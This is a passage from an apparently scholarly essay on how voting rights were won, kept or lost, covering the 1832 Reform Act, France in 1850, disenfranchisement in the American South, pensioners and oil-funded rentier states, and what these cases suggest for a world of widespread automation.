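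This explains why England had so few police, according to Cox and colleagues. Landowners knew that professional police could control crowds, but they feared that the Crown would use such forces against them, as kings had done on the Continent. They preferred to keep order themselves as unpaid magistrates and volunteer cavalry. In their account, the Whigs removed this obstacle in three steps:

1. The Civil List Act of 1831 brought civil spending under Parliament's annual control.
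2. The 1832 Act reduced the influence of the Crown and great landowners over elections, partly by giving the vote to property owners who were harder to control.
3. An act of 1835 gave 178 towns councils elected by local taxpayers and required them to set up police forces.

On this view, the new voters were valuable because they could pay for a stronger state, but they would pay only if they could control how it spent their money. This version of the economic explanation is close to Bates and Lien's bargain between ruler and taxpayers. It also explains why the Act took votes from some of the poor. Landlords could often tell poor voters how to vote, so those votes strengthened the landlords, whom the Whigs wanted to weaken.

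Cox and colleagues offer a different interpretation of the link between riots and the 1831 election. Landowners near the riots had to guard their own property, call out volunteers and pay for prosecutions. They may have turned to the Whigs because keeping order had become expensive, not because they expected a revolution. Cox and colleagues support this with results from before and after the election:

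- In November 1830 the Whigs brought down Wellington's government with a vote on the Civil List. County members were more likely to vote with them if their county had had more riots. Members from rotten boroughs were less likely to do so.
- In 1837 and 1838 new police forces cost about 7 old pence per person in towns with a typical level of rioting nearby in 1830–31, and about 4 in towns with none.

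Cox and colleagues argue that the second result contradicts the threat explanation, because the reform of 1832 should have ended the danger of revolution. But the reform gave the labourers nothing, so people in nearby towns still had reason to fear them. Places with many rioters may also have had more poverty and crime, which would be a reason to spend more on police anyway.

They also ask why only voters close to the riots would have feared revolution. Educated people read the same newspapers and wrote to each other, so someone in Cornwall could have learned about the danger in Kent. This objection is good if voters assessed risks calmly and believed what they read, but less convincing if seeing a neighbour's barn on fire frightens people more than reading about it.

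The two sides disagree about how newspapers covered the riots. According to Cox and colleagues, newspapers printed little about the riots before mid-November 1830 and never suggested that they could lead to revolution. Aidt and Franck cite the historian Charles Tilly, who found that London newspapers that autumn reflected widespread concern about a joint uprising of farm labourers and industrial workers. They also quote the king's representative in Kent, who told the government that the rioters were people "who wish Revolution in England".

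Cox and colleagues also counted topics in parliamentary speeches on reform. More than a fifth of speeches typically mentioned the influence of the Crown and landowners, while well under a tenth mentioned disorder. But the bill abolished rotten boroughs, so speakers could hardly avoid discussing influence, and politicians who feared a mob had good reason not to admit it.

The weakest part of their account is the claim that voters in 1831 supported the Whigs to get police forces. The government did not announce its interest in police reform until that December, after the election. Robert Peel, a leading Tory, had already founded London's professional police in 1829, so a voter who wanted police had at least as much reason to choose the Tories. The cost of keeping order may still have turned voters against a Tory government that had failed to protect them, but the Whigs had been in office for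 five months by the time of the election.

### What investors feared

Investors in government bonds lose money if they misjudge a political crisis, so they have less reason than politicians to exaggerate or hide their fears. *How Did Britain Democratize?* (Dasgupta and Ziblatt, 2015) uses bond prices to estimate how risky British politics seemed around the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. It also examines 1842 and 1848, when the government refused demands from the Chartists, a mass movement for universal male suffrage.

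The bonds were consols, which paid £3 a year for ever on each £100 of debt. The yield is the annual payment divided by the market price. If the price falls from £90 to £75 because investors fear that payments will stop, the yield rises from 3.3 to 4 percent. Dasgupta and Ziblatt measure how far yields rose from their lowest to their highest point in the roughly four years around each episode. They compare these rises with those in other periods of the same length in Britain and during political crises elsewhere in western Europe.

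| Episode | Outcome | Rise in yield, lowest to highest | Share of British periods, 1825–90, with a smaller rise | Rank among 19 European episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Reform | 20.5% | 88% | 10th |
| 1842 | Refusal | 15.7% | 70% | 13th |
| 1848 | Refusal | 19.5% | 84% | 12th |
| 1867 | Reform | 9.6% | 57% | 16th |
| 1884 | Reform | 6.4% | 25% | 18th |

The threat explanation works best for 1832. At the height of the crisis, consols were worth 16.6 percent less than before it. If investors expected a revolution to make the bonds worthless, and nothing else had lowered the price, they put the chance of revolution at about one in six. Their actual estimate was probably lower, because they had other worries. For example, the revolution in Paris in July 1830 had already raised yields sharply.

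The threat explanation fits the 1884 reform poorly. Bond yields rose more in three-quarters of comparable periods, yet this reform gave the vote to many more men than the 1832 reform did. Investors may have been calm because they expected Parliament to concede in time, but on that argument any level of yields would fit the theory. The 1867 reform falls between the other two, with yields rising only slightly more than in a typical period.

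Bond yields fell after the reforms, and often began to fall months before a bill became law. Dasgupta and Ziblatt infer that investors expected reform to make the country more stable. But yields also fell after the government defeated the Chartists, so investors seem to have seen repression as an effective alternative.

The level of risk alone did not determine what the government did. Bond yields rose by almost the same amount in the crises of 1832 and 1848, but the government conceded in 1832 and refused in 1848. In 1848 it enrolled 85,000 special constables to help control the Chartists in London. Many middle-class men who might have supported protests in 1832 could vote by then and had more reason to defend the system. The Chartists also wanted far more than the Whigs had offered in 1832, so the elite would have lost more by giving way.

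Bond yields measure the risk that investors will lose money, which is broader than the risk of revolution. Dasgupta and Ziblatt use daily and weekly prices to find sudden changes in yields, and financial newspapers to identify the events behind them. Some changes followed unrest, including the Swing riots, but others followed deadlock in Parliament. A long dispute between the Lords and the Commons could worry investors even if nobody expected an uprising.

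Cox and colleagues reject even the more limited claim about 1832. They cite unpublished work by Cox and Saiegh concluding that investors did not sell consols, banknotes and Bank of England shares as they would have if they had expected revolutionaries to overthrow the government. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret the same price movements. A fall of one-sixth is large for British government bonds, but yields in the Netherlands rose by 78 percent around the reform of 1848.

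### More unrest and fewer seats in Russia

The British evidence suggests that unrest helped reform, at least in 1831. In Russia, however, Dower, Finkel and colleagues found that peasants received fewer seats in the zemstva (local assemblies) in places where they had rebelled more often.

Records of peasant unrest are incomplete, and officials in some districts may have reported it more carefully than those in others. Dower, Finkel and colleagues therefore use two instruments for unrest, the historical extent of serfdom and religious division in each district. Both are related to how often peasants rebelled. But serfdom may have affected the distribution of seats in other ways, since districts with many former serfs also often had strong noble landowners who wanted seats for themselves.

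The Russian result doesn't necessarily contradict the threat explanation, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's model people who pose a constant threat are less likely to win the vote than people who pose an occasional one. The Swing riots were a sudden outbreak, whereas the Russian figures count how often peasants rebelled over many years. Both results fit the model if the British riots reflect a temporary threat and the Russian rebellions a constant one.

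The Russian figures don't clearly distinguish constant unrest from one very bad year, though. Peasant unrest jumped in 1861, when the government announced the terms on which it would free the serfs, so a district's high count could reflect either. The theory makes opposite predictions for the two cases. If the high counts mostly reflect 1861, the result would be evidence against the theory.

A simpler explanation is that the government did not want rebellious peasants in the new assemblies, which had to work with local landowners and raise local taxes. It could give more seats to peasants who seemed loyal and keep the others in a small minority. This would have produced the same pattern even if officials had never considered whether peasants trusted promises of future benefits.

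The British evidence helps only a little in choosing between these explanations. Aidt and Franck also collected data on food riots and rural labour riots in the decades before 1830, as a rough measure of where unrest recurred. These earlier riots had no clear effect on the 1831 election. But Parliament set the same property rules for labourers in calm and restless counties, so it could not reward or punish particular districts as the Russian government could.

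## What happened to voting rights when a group's importance fell

The middle-class reformers who gained the vote in 1832 kept it long after the protests had died down. A forecast of how automation could affect voting rights depends on whether rights persist in this way, because most of the workers and soldiers whom machines might replace can already vote.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, a group that grows weaker should keep its voting rights. If those rights instead depend on a group's current power, the group should lose the vote or its vote should count for less. Most of the models assume that the vote is permanent, so the best evidence comes from groups that became less useful, less able to bargain or less dangerous after winning it.

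### France in 1850

The revolution of February 1848 raised the French electorate from about 246,000 to nearly 10 million. In June the army crushed a workers' uprising in Paris, and in May 1849 conservatives won a majority in parliament. When socialists won by-elections in early 1850, the conservative majority decided to take the vote away from some of the people who had elected them.

The constitution ruled out a tax requirement and fixed the voting age at 21. According to Bateman's *Democratic Exclusion* (2013), the conservatives got around these rules with a law of 31 May 1850 that raised the residence requirement from six months to three years. Three years on the tax lists counted as proof of residence. A worker who lived with his employer could use the employer's declaration instead, but if he had changed jobs, he needed one from each employer. The law also excluded men convicted of vagrancy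 or of attacking "the principle of property".

The interior minister argued that the six-month rule had put elections in the hands of "a floating mass" with no interest in local affairs, as The Spectator reported that month. The conservative leader Adolphe Thiers called the same people the "vile multitude".

The law removed 2,963,734 men, or 30 percent of the electorate. The common estimate is slightly lower, at 2.8 million. Paris lost 57 percent of its voters and the textile city of Lille lost 80 percent. In the mostly rural department of Côte-d'Or, the loss was at most about 15 percent, according to Girollet's *La délimitation de la citoyenneté en Côte-d'Or*. Girollet suspects that officials may have manipulated the statistics.

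Lille's mills needed their workers as much in 1850 as in 1848, so a fall in the value of their labour does not explain why these men lost the vote. The defeat of June 1848 had reduced the danger that they would revolt, but the by-elections had made their votes a greater threat. This fits the threat explanation only if an elite can take the vote back once the danger of revolt has passed. Opponents of the law collected about half a million signatures, but no uprising followed.

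Frenchmen who had lost the vote in 1850 regained it because of a quarrel within the elite. In November 1851 the president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, asked parliament to restore male suffrage and lost by 355 votes to 348. He seized power on 2 December and restored male suffrage himself. But his government redrew the districts to suit its own candidates, paid for their campaigns and obstructed their rivals, to stop voters from removing it from power.

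### Reformers who took votes away

Reformers, as well as conservatives, removed voters. In the United States before the Civil War, many of the state conventions that abolished property and tax requirements for white men also restricted voting by free Black men. Bateman, in *Disenfranchising Democracy* (2018), finds that the politicians most in favor of extending the vote to more white men tended to be those most in favor of restricting it for Black men. In 1821, for example, New York let white men qualify by paying tax, serving in the militia or working on the roads, but required Black men to own property worth $250.

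Bateman argues that the two changes served the same purpose. Politicians who want to stay in power for a long time can choose their voters by adding some groups and removing others, then justify the result with a story about who belongs to the nation. He thinks this outcome was neither inevitable nor unique to America, since other coalitions could have chosen differently.

Voting rights can expand for some groups while shrinking for others. Free Black men in New York were no less useful in 1821 than in 1800, but they lost voting rights because the coalition in power could win without them and the new white voters did not defend them. Women in Utah lost the vote in a similar way in 1887, when Congress removed it as part of its campaign against Mormon polygamy.

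### The American South after 1890

According to the political scientist Richard Valelly, whom Bateman cites, the removal of Black voters in the South was the largest by an otherwise stable democracy. About 180,000 Black men had served in the Union army, and southern landowners still relied on Black workers to grow cotton, but neither military service nor economic usefulness protected their vote in this case.

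Black men in the South voted in large numbers at first. In 1876 about 75 percent of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and 78 percent in South Carolina. By 1877 white Democrats had taken control of every southern state government, often through violence, but many Black men kept voting. Federal prosecutors still prosecuted fraud and intimidation, and Black southerners still won some seats in Congress.

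Federal protection for Black voters ended in the 1890s. Southern Democrats in the Senate blocked a bill to strengthen federal election supervision, and in 1894 Congress repealed laws that had let federal agents police elections. The Republicans, who had written those laws, no longer fought for them. They won large national majorities in 1894 and 1896 with hardly any southern support. In the South, the Populists, a farmers' party, were challenging the Democrats, which gave Democratic leaders a reason to stop Black people from voting before a rival party could win their support.

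Mississippi adopted a poll tax and a literacy test in 1890, and by 1908 all eleven former Confederate states had similar restrictions. A poll tax was usually $1 or $2 a year, or about $30 to $60 in 2022 dollars. Voters had to pay it months before the election, and in some states also had to pay for earlier years they had missed. Local officials decided who passed the literacy tests. Southern turnout in presidential elections fell from over 60 percent in 1888 to an average of less than 26 percent between 1904 and 1948, according to *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* (Gray and Jenkins, 2024).

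Scholars disagree about how much of this the laws caused. Gray and Jenkins compare states before and after they introduced or dropped each restriction, and estimate that a poll tax was associated with a fall of about 18 percentage points in southern turnout and a literacy test with a fall of about 8. They don't claim to have proved that the laws caused these falls. Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2024), in *Disenfranchisement*, find that the larger fall in Black turnout came earlier, through violence, fraud and confusing ballot rules. Some states made voters put separate ballots into as many as eight boxes and rejected all of a voter's ballots if one was in the wrong box.

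Black men began losing the vote while the law still promised them equal rights, which matters for anyone watching for similar changes elsewhere. Most poll taxes and literacy tests required changes to state constitutions, and Democrats could not get the votes for these until they had kept many Black men from the polls. The constitutional changes then entrenched the loss.

### What Black workers lost

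In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, Naidu (2012) estimates how the legal restrictions on voting affected politics, schools and farming. He compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders from 1870 to 1920. These counties had similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but their states introduced restrictions at different times. The table gives the estimated effect of one additional law, either a poll tax or a literacy test.

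| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Turnout for president | Down 8–12% |
| Turnout for Congress | Down 10–15% |
| Turnout for governor | Down 20–22% |
| Teachers per Black child | Down 10–23% |
| Teachers per white child | No clear change |
| Farm value per acre | Up about 3.5% |
| Black population | Down about 4% |

This design does not measure any decline that happened equally on both sides of a border. If violence was keeping Black men from voting in both counties, the estimates would not show it, so Naidu's findings and those of Jones and colleagues could both be right.

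Naidu explains the economic results with a model in which politicians give less weight to people who find it harder to vote. The politicians cut taxes on land and spend less on Black schools, and some Black workers leave. Wages rise a little because labour is scarcer, but landowners save more in tax than they pay in extra wages, so land becomes more valuable. He calculates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 percent of their annual income and that landowners gained 12 percent.

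These results directly challenge the idea that economic dependence protects political rights. Landowners needed Black workers and lost some of them because of the restrictions, but still gained overall. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?* (2025), a study of Reconstruction, provides similar evidence. It finds that Black people made greater economic and social advances where federal enforcement had been stronger, but that these advances were weaker in the cotton-plantation zones, where landowners depended most on their labour.

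Black workers kept some bargaining power because they could move. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that cutting Black schooling further would drive workers away and cause "a complication of the labor problem". Some places kept good Black schools for this reason, but the threat of leaving gave Black workers much less protection than the vote had.

Naidu's income figures are less certain than his turnout figures. States passed segregation laws in the same period, which could explain part of the effect, and workers who moved across a state border would exaggerate the difference between neighbouring counties. When he uses all southern counties instead of border pairs, the effect on land values is about half as large and no longer statistically clear. But he finds no effect when he compares neighbouring counties within the same state, as one would expect if the voting restrictions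 were responsible.

### Soldiers and factory workers who kept the vote

No democracy seems to have taken the vote from young men because it stopped conscripting them. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and released them by 1963, and Parliament lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. The United States gave 18-year-olds the vote by constitutional amendment in 1971 and ended its draft in 1973. Congress made no serious attempt to reverse the amendment.

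France conscripted men for decades while denying them the vote during their service. Bateman notes that parliament took the vote from soldiers on active duty in 1872, a year after restoring it. Soldiers regained it in 1945. The last conscripts went home in 2001, and by then people no longer treated military service as a reason for having the vote.

These cases count against a simple version of the military explanation, in which men have rights only while the army needs them. They don't show what would happen if armies needed almost nobody. Britain's regular forces are still about 0.2 percent of its population and America's about 0.4 percent. Governments can also bring back conscription, as Sweden did in 2017 after ending it in 2010, and American men still have to register for a possible draft.

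Industrial workers kept the vote too, although they lost much of their ability to stop production. Neither Britain nor the United States restored property requirements for voting as unions shrank. British unions had about 13 million members in 1979 and now have fewer than half as many. In the United States, unions represented roughly a third of workers in the mid-1950s and represent about a tenth today.

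Working-class participation in British elections declined. In *Policy Alienation, Social Alienation and Working-Class Abstention in Britain, 1964–2010* (2018), the political scientist Oliver Heath finds that working-class and middle-class people voted at similar rates in the 1960s, but that a large gap had opened by 2010. He links the gap to the shrinking number of working-class politicians. A group can therefore lose influence without anyone changing the law, but unlike most Black southerners in 1910, people who abstain can still decide to vote at the next election.

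### Pensioners and people on public support

Retired people are the best example of a large group that produces little for the market but has considerable political power. They can't strike, and governments don't need them as soldiers, but they vote in large numbers. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average wage growth and 2.5 percent, but they froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016. A new government withdrew a winter heating payment from most pensioners in 2024, then restored it to most of them the following year.

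Pensioners can vote against politicians who want to disenfranchise them. But they also have other advantages that people displaced by machines might lack. Most worked for decades, and many own their homes. Younger voters also expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in how the state treats retired people. They would not have the same reason to expect to be displaced by machines unless automation threatened most jobs.

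People on poor relief had none of these advantages, and the law long treated their dependence as a reason to exclude them. Britain's 1832 Act barred men in the boroughs from voting if they had received parish relief in the previous year. John Stuart Mill, who wanted votes for women and most workers, argued in 1861 that receiving relief should be a "peremptory disqualification", because people who could not support themselves had no claim to spend other people's money.

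Parliament removed the bar in stages. From 1885 a man could receive medical help from the parish without losing his vote. Under the 1908 law that introduced old-age pensions, nobody lost the vote by accepting one. The 1918 Act abolished the disqualification. A few years later Britain had mass unemployment, which reached almost 3 million in the early 1930s, and the unemployed went on voting.

The votes of people on poor relief did not always decide how the state treated them. In the 1920s some elected poor-law boards paid more generous relief than the government thought they could afford. A 1926 law let the minister of health replace such boards with his own appointees, and he did so in three areas, including West Ham in London. Recipients there could still vote for Parliament, but they no longer elected the body that set their income.

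During the Depression, when about a quarter of the US workforce was unemployed, several states still had laws against voting by paupers, but officials rarely enforced them. This is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a large share of voters suddenly has no work, and it is moderately encouraging. But people expected the unemployed to work again, and within a decade the country needed them in factories and in the army.

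In every case where a group kept its voting rights after becoming less important, most working-age adults still had jobs and governments still relied on people to fill their armies and police forces. Pensioners had working children, and former factory workers found jobs in shops, offices and hospitals. There has never been a democracy in which neither employers nor armies had any use for most voters.

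### Why taking the vote away is difficult

The most obvious protection for a group's voting rights is a party that relies on its votes. Such a party will usually defend the group's right to vote, and even rival parties may prefer competing for those votes to provoking a fight. In 2006 the US Senate renewed the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters, by 98 votes to 0. But a party may stop defending voters it no longer needs, as the Republicans did with Black voters in the South in the 1890s.

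Courts can protect voting rights if judges are willing to act and officials obey their rulings. The Fifteenth Amendment forbade states to exclude voters by race, so southern states used laws that did not mention race to keep Black citizens from voting. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Black voters, partly because it doubted that it could enforce such an order.

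Seizing power is also hard to organise, because many people have to cooperate. Soldiers, police and officials each have to decide whether to obey, and each is safer on the winning side. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Members got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, while soldiers inside refrained from using lethal force. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 another court sentenced him to life in prison.

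Citizens face a coordination problem of their own, which Barry Weingast describes in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his example, a government can take 3 units from either of two groups. A group loses 1 unit by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If the government takes from both, each has good reason to resist if it expects the other to. If the government takes from only one, the other would lose 1 unit by resisting and recover nothing, so it will help only if it fears being next.

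Constitutions and elections make it easier for people to agree on when to resist. A cancelled election is an obvious violation that affects everyone, whereas a three-year residence rule or a literacy test affects some people much more than others. Weingast's argument therefore fits both the rapid resistance in Seoul and white southerners' weak resistance to laws aimed at Black voters, even though those laws also disenfranchised many poor white men.

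Norms also matter, but they are hard to measure separately from interests. Few politicians in a democracy would now propose taking the vote from unemployed people, even if their party would gain. The norm is weaker when people seem to have forfeited the right through their own conduct. Using estimates for 2010, Bateman reports that laws barring people with felony convictions from voting excluded nearly 8 percent of Black American adults, and more than 20 percent in Florida, Kentucky and Virginia. France's 1850 vagrancy rule and Britain's pauper rule had a similar logic.

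### Income and the survival of democracy

The most hopeful statistical evidence is that rich democracies seldom collapse. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi study 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Democracies with an annual income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 prices, lasted about eight years on average. No democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when income per person was $6,055, or roughly $18,000 in today's money. Democracies above that level survived for a combined total of more than 700 years, while 39 poorer ones collapsed.

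One explanation is that people in a rich country have more to lose from a violent struggle and less to gain from winning it. Boix makes a similar argument about wealthy owners. Przeworski and Limongi found little evidence that growth turned dictatorships into democracies, so income seemed to matter more for keeping political rights than for gaining them.

Later research has weakened the case that higher income causes democracies to survive. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2009), Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared found that income no longer predicts whether a democracy survives once they allow for lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history. Rich democracies may be stable because of institutions that also made them rich, in which case further growth would not make them more stable.

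Thailand was near the income threshold, about as rich as Argentina had been in 1975, when its army overthrew an elected government in 2006. The army did so again in 2014, when the country was richer. Hungary was well above the threshold when V-Dem's 2020 report stopped classifying it as a democracy. Its citizens could still vote, but the governing party had rewritten the electoral rules and gained control of much of the media. Przeworski and Limongi counted changes of regime, so their method was not designed to detect such a gradual decline. South Korea's recovery in 2024 fits their finding better.

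Even if income protects democracy, the evidence comes from countries where income reached most people through work. Wages and salaries make up more than half of national income in most rich democracies, and taxes on them fund much of government spending. Automation could make a country far richer while most of its people earned less. Average income alone would not show whether they still had much to lose from a struggle or any bargaining power.

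## States that draw their income from oil instead of labour

Some countries have already become rich without paying out most of their income as wages. Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, produces roughly a tenth of the world's oil with about 75,000 employees, in a country of about 35 million people. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because their governments depend on rents, which here means payments for oil far above what it costs to produce. These countries are the closest existing examples of states whose governments need little from their people.

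### How oil revenue can weaken citizens

The usual argument has four steps:

1. The government sells oil abroad, or takes most of the profit from companies that do. It has little need to tax its people, so they have no taxes to withhold.
2. It spends part of the money on public jobs, housing and subsidies, which give people a reason not to press for political rights.
3. It spends another part on soldiers, police and intelligence services, to deal with people whom the benefits don't satisfy.
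4. Oil creates few jobs, and many other businesses live on government contracts, so few people can stop production or finance an opposition.

Saudi Arabia did several of these things at once in early 2011, when protests were bringing down governments in Tunisia and Egypt. The king announced about $130 billion of new spending, including housing, unemployment benefits and 60,000 jobs in the security forces.

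In theory, oil could also make a government less secure. Oil revenue pays for the transfers that prevent revolt in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but it makes power more valuable, so opponents have more reason to seize it. Oil workers can also have leverage even when they are few. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by about 37,000 Iranian oil workers cut production from around 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million. The shah could not quickly replace them, and he left the country in January 1979.

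### Comparing oil states with other countries

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and measured oil by the value of fuel exports as a percentage of national income. He examined whether countries with more oil had lower scores five years later, holding constant their income, their earlier score, the Muslim share of their population, membership of the Western group of industrial countries, and the year.

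In Kuwait and Nigeria, fuel exports came to about 45 percent of national income, and the estimates imply that dependence on that scale lowers a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. An oil discovery also makes a country richer, which favours democracy, so the net effect is smaller and depends on how poor the country was. For a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year, the estimated fall is 0.93 points if income per person was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

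Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil exports, but crop exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private owners instead of the state.

The evidence for the separate steps is weaker. Countries that relied more on taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. But the link with taxes disappeared when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. He also quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who saw little evidence that taxpayers there had ever demanded representation in return, and said that heavy taxes had led to revolts instead. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't have significantly more soldiers.

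The larger problem is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways these controls miss. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer significant once he allowed for lasting differences between countries.

### Comparing each country with itself

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 for up to 163 countries. They followed each country as its resource income rose and fell, to account for lasting differences between countries. They found no general harm to democracy, and in their main test more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also looked separately at 53 countries that relied on resources. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in 8 of them and rise in 19, while the other 26 had no clear pattern.

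*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and also allowed for lasting differences between countries, but let the effect of oil change around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies controlled most oil production in poorer countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, mostly between 1973 and 1976. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil weakens democracy by enriching governments, it should have had little effect before this shift.

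The table shows how often countries became democracies, depending on whether their yearly oil income per person was below or above a threshold.

| Threshold | 1940–1980, below | 1940–1980, above | 1981–2002, below | 1981–2002, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.67% a year | 1.74% a year | 3.70% a year | 1.56% a year |
| $500 | 1.66% a year | 1.90% a year | 3.51% a year | 0.74% a year |

Oil states as a whole became democracies at almost the same rate after 1980 as before, while the rate elsewhere more than doubled. This is why Andersen and Ross object that the analysis of the 53 countries has no comparison group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic as their income grew, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same years.

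The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether one relationship should hold for two centuries, and less about the data. Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, since no country produced much oil before 1918 and few governments kept most of the profit before the 1970s. But they chose the dividing year after seeing the data, and in their main test the overall effect of oil is clearly negative only if the later period begins in 1982 or after. Many of the largest producers are in the Middle East and North Africa, so something else that kept that region autocratic in the 1980s could produce the same pattern.

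The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 1984 as the dividing year, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 4.7 points out of 100 over five years. With 1980, the drop is only 1 point. Andersen and Ross report smaller long-run effects, 2.9 and 0.6 points, which looks like an arithmetic error. In their model, about 60 percent of any change carries over into the next five years, so the long-run effect of a lasting rise in oil income should be roughly two and a half times the five-year effect.

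### Autocracies that last and democracies that may not fail

Later research mostly supports a narrower claim. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative relationship between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied by region and with a country's institutions. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) concludes that oil makes autocracies last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy.

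Reverse causation probably doesn't explain the link between oil and autocracy. Oil companies invest less in countries with bad governments, so autocracies tend to find and pump less oil than they otherwise would. That would make any harmful effect of oil look smaller than it is.

The evidence on countries that are already democracies is mixed. Some of the studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable. Others find no such benefit, and a few suggest that oil helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms weaker ones. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) finds that sudden gains in resource income have no effect on the political system in democracies. So oil seems to do more to stop people gaining political rights than to remove rights they already have.

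### The Gulf monarchies

Kuwait's rulers once needed their richest subjects because the pearl trade paid for much of the state. When several leading merchants moved to Bahrain in 1910 in protest at new taxes, the ruler gave way to get them back. In 1938 the leading families elected a council that tried to take control of public money, including the first payments from the oil company, but the ruler dissolved it within months. Large oil exports began in 1946. Jill Crystal, whose study Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants, who lost political influence but shared in the new wealth.

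Citizens now make up about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and about a third in Kuwait. They pay no income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and often have well-paid government jobs. Migrants do most of the other work. Their right to stay usually depends on an employer, and in much of the Gulf they can be deported for striking. The Gulf states need migrants' labour but can replace almost any individual migrant.

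Qatar is an example of how easily citizens in this position can lose voting rights. In October 2021 they elected two-thirds of a national council for the first time. Three years later the government held a referendum on abolishing these elections, and about 90 percent of voters voted in favour.

Kuwait fits the theory less well, because it has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, and members could question ministers and force them out. The emir suspended it in 1976 and 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family needed support from Kuwaitis and foreign governments, and promised to restore parliament. Elections followed in 1992. In May 2024 another emir suspended parliament for up to four years.

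### Norway

Norwegian men had the vote from 1898 and women from 1913, long before the first large oil discovery in 1969. Voters, parties and courts could therefore influence how the oil income was used. The state puts most of it into a fund that invests abroad and is worth around $2 trillion. Governments aim to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year.

Norway is often cited as proof that an oil-rich country can be democratic, but it is weaker evidence that a democracy can last when the state doesn't need its people's work. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and Norwegians still pay high taxes, which together with other ordinary revenue cover most public spending. In 1995 fuel exports came to 13 percent of Norway's national income, compared with 46 percent of Kuwait's.

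Guyana may become a harder test, because it was much poorer when it began producing oil in 2019 and has fewer than a million people. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory suggests.

### Venezuela

Venezuela elected its governments from 1958 and remained a democracy in the 1970s, while most of South America was under military rule. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil helped, because the government could pay for schools and subsidies without taxing the rich heavily, so the rich had less reason to support a coup.

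Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and this arrangement broke down. Hundreds of people died in 1989 when the government suppressed riots over higher prices, and two coup attempts failed in 1992. Hugo Chávez, who had led the first, won the 1998 presidential election.

In December 2002 managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force Chávez out. Production collapsed, but Chávez, unlike the shah, outlasted the strikers. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, nearly half the company's staff, and took direct control of its revenue just before a long rise in oil prices. The money paid for clinics, schooling and cheap food in poor areas. It also gave the government a way to punish opponents. After several million people signed petitions for a recall vote against Chávez, their names became public. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, 2011) estimates that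 signing reduced people's earnings by about 5 percent.

Oil money helped Chávez weaken democracy, but his successor, Nicolás Maduro, did the most open damage when oil income was much lower. Oil prices fell by half in late 2014. The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament the following year, but judges loyal to Maduro blocked most of what it tried to do. Oil production fell by more than three-quarters between 2014 and 2020, yet Maduro stayed in office with the army's support, and Venezuelans did not regain their political rights.

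### How far the comparison with automation holds

Oil states are good evidence that a government can keep its citizens comfortable for decades while giving them little power. They are weaker evidence about a world without work, because the Gulf economies could not run without the millions of migrants who build the cities, staff the hospitals and drive the trucks. Machines could do such work without being able to strike or leave, so full automation would reduce employers' dependence on workers further than any oil state has.

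Oil states also depend on foreigners to buy their oil and often to defend them. Kuwait's parliament returned partly because its rulers needed outside help. A large country with its own machines, factories and energy could be much less exposed to pressure from abroad. It would also be less exposed to swings in the price of a single export, which contributed heavily to Venezuela's crises.

Oil lies within a country's territory and in most countries belongs by law to the state. Profits from machines would go to firms first, though writers who compare AI to oil sometimes assume they would go straight to the government. Oil profits also went to firms first before the 1970s, and there is no clear evidence that oil harmed democracy in that period. This is only partly reassuring, because those oil companies were foreign, whereas the owners of the machines might be citizens with a great deal of influence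 over their own government.

A government also can't seize software as easily as it can seize an oil well. Firms could move computing abroad or report their profits in another country, so the government would have to bargain with them, as the king does with the merchant in Bates and Lien. A state that depended on taxes from such firms would have reason to listen to their owners, but not to people who owned nothing.

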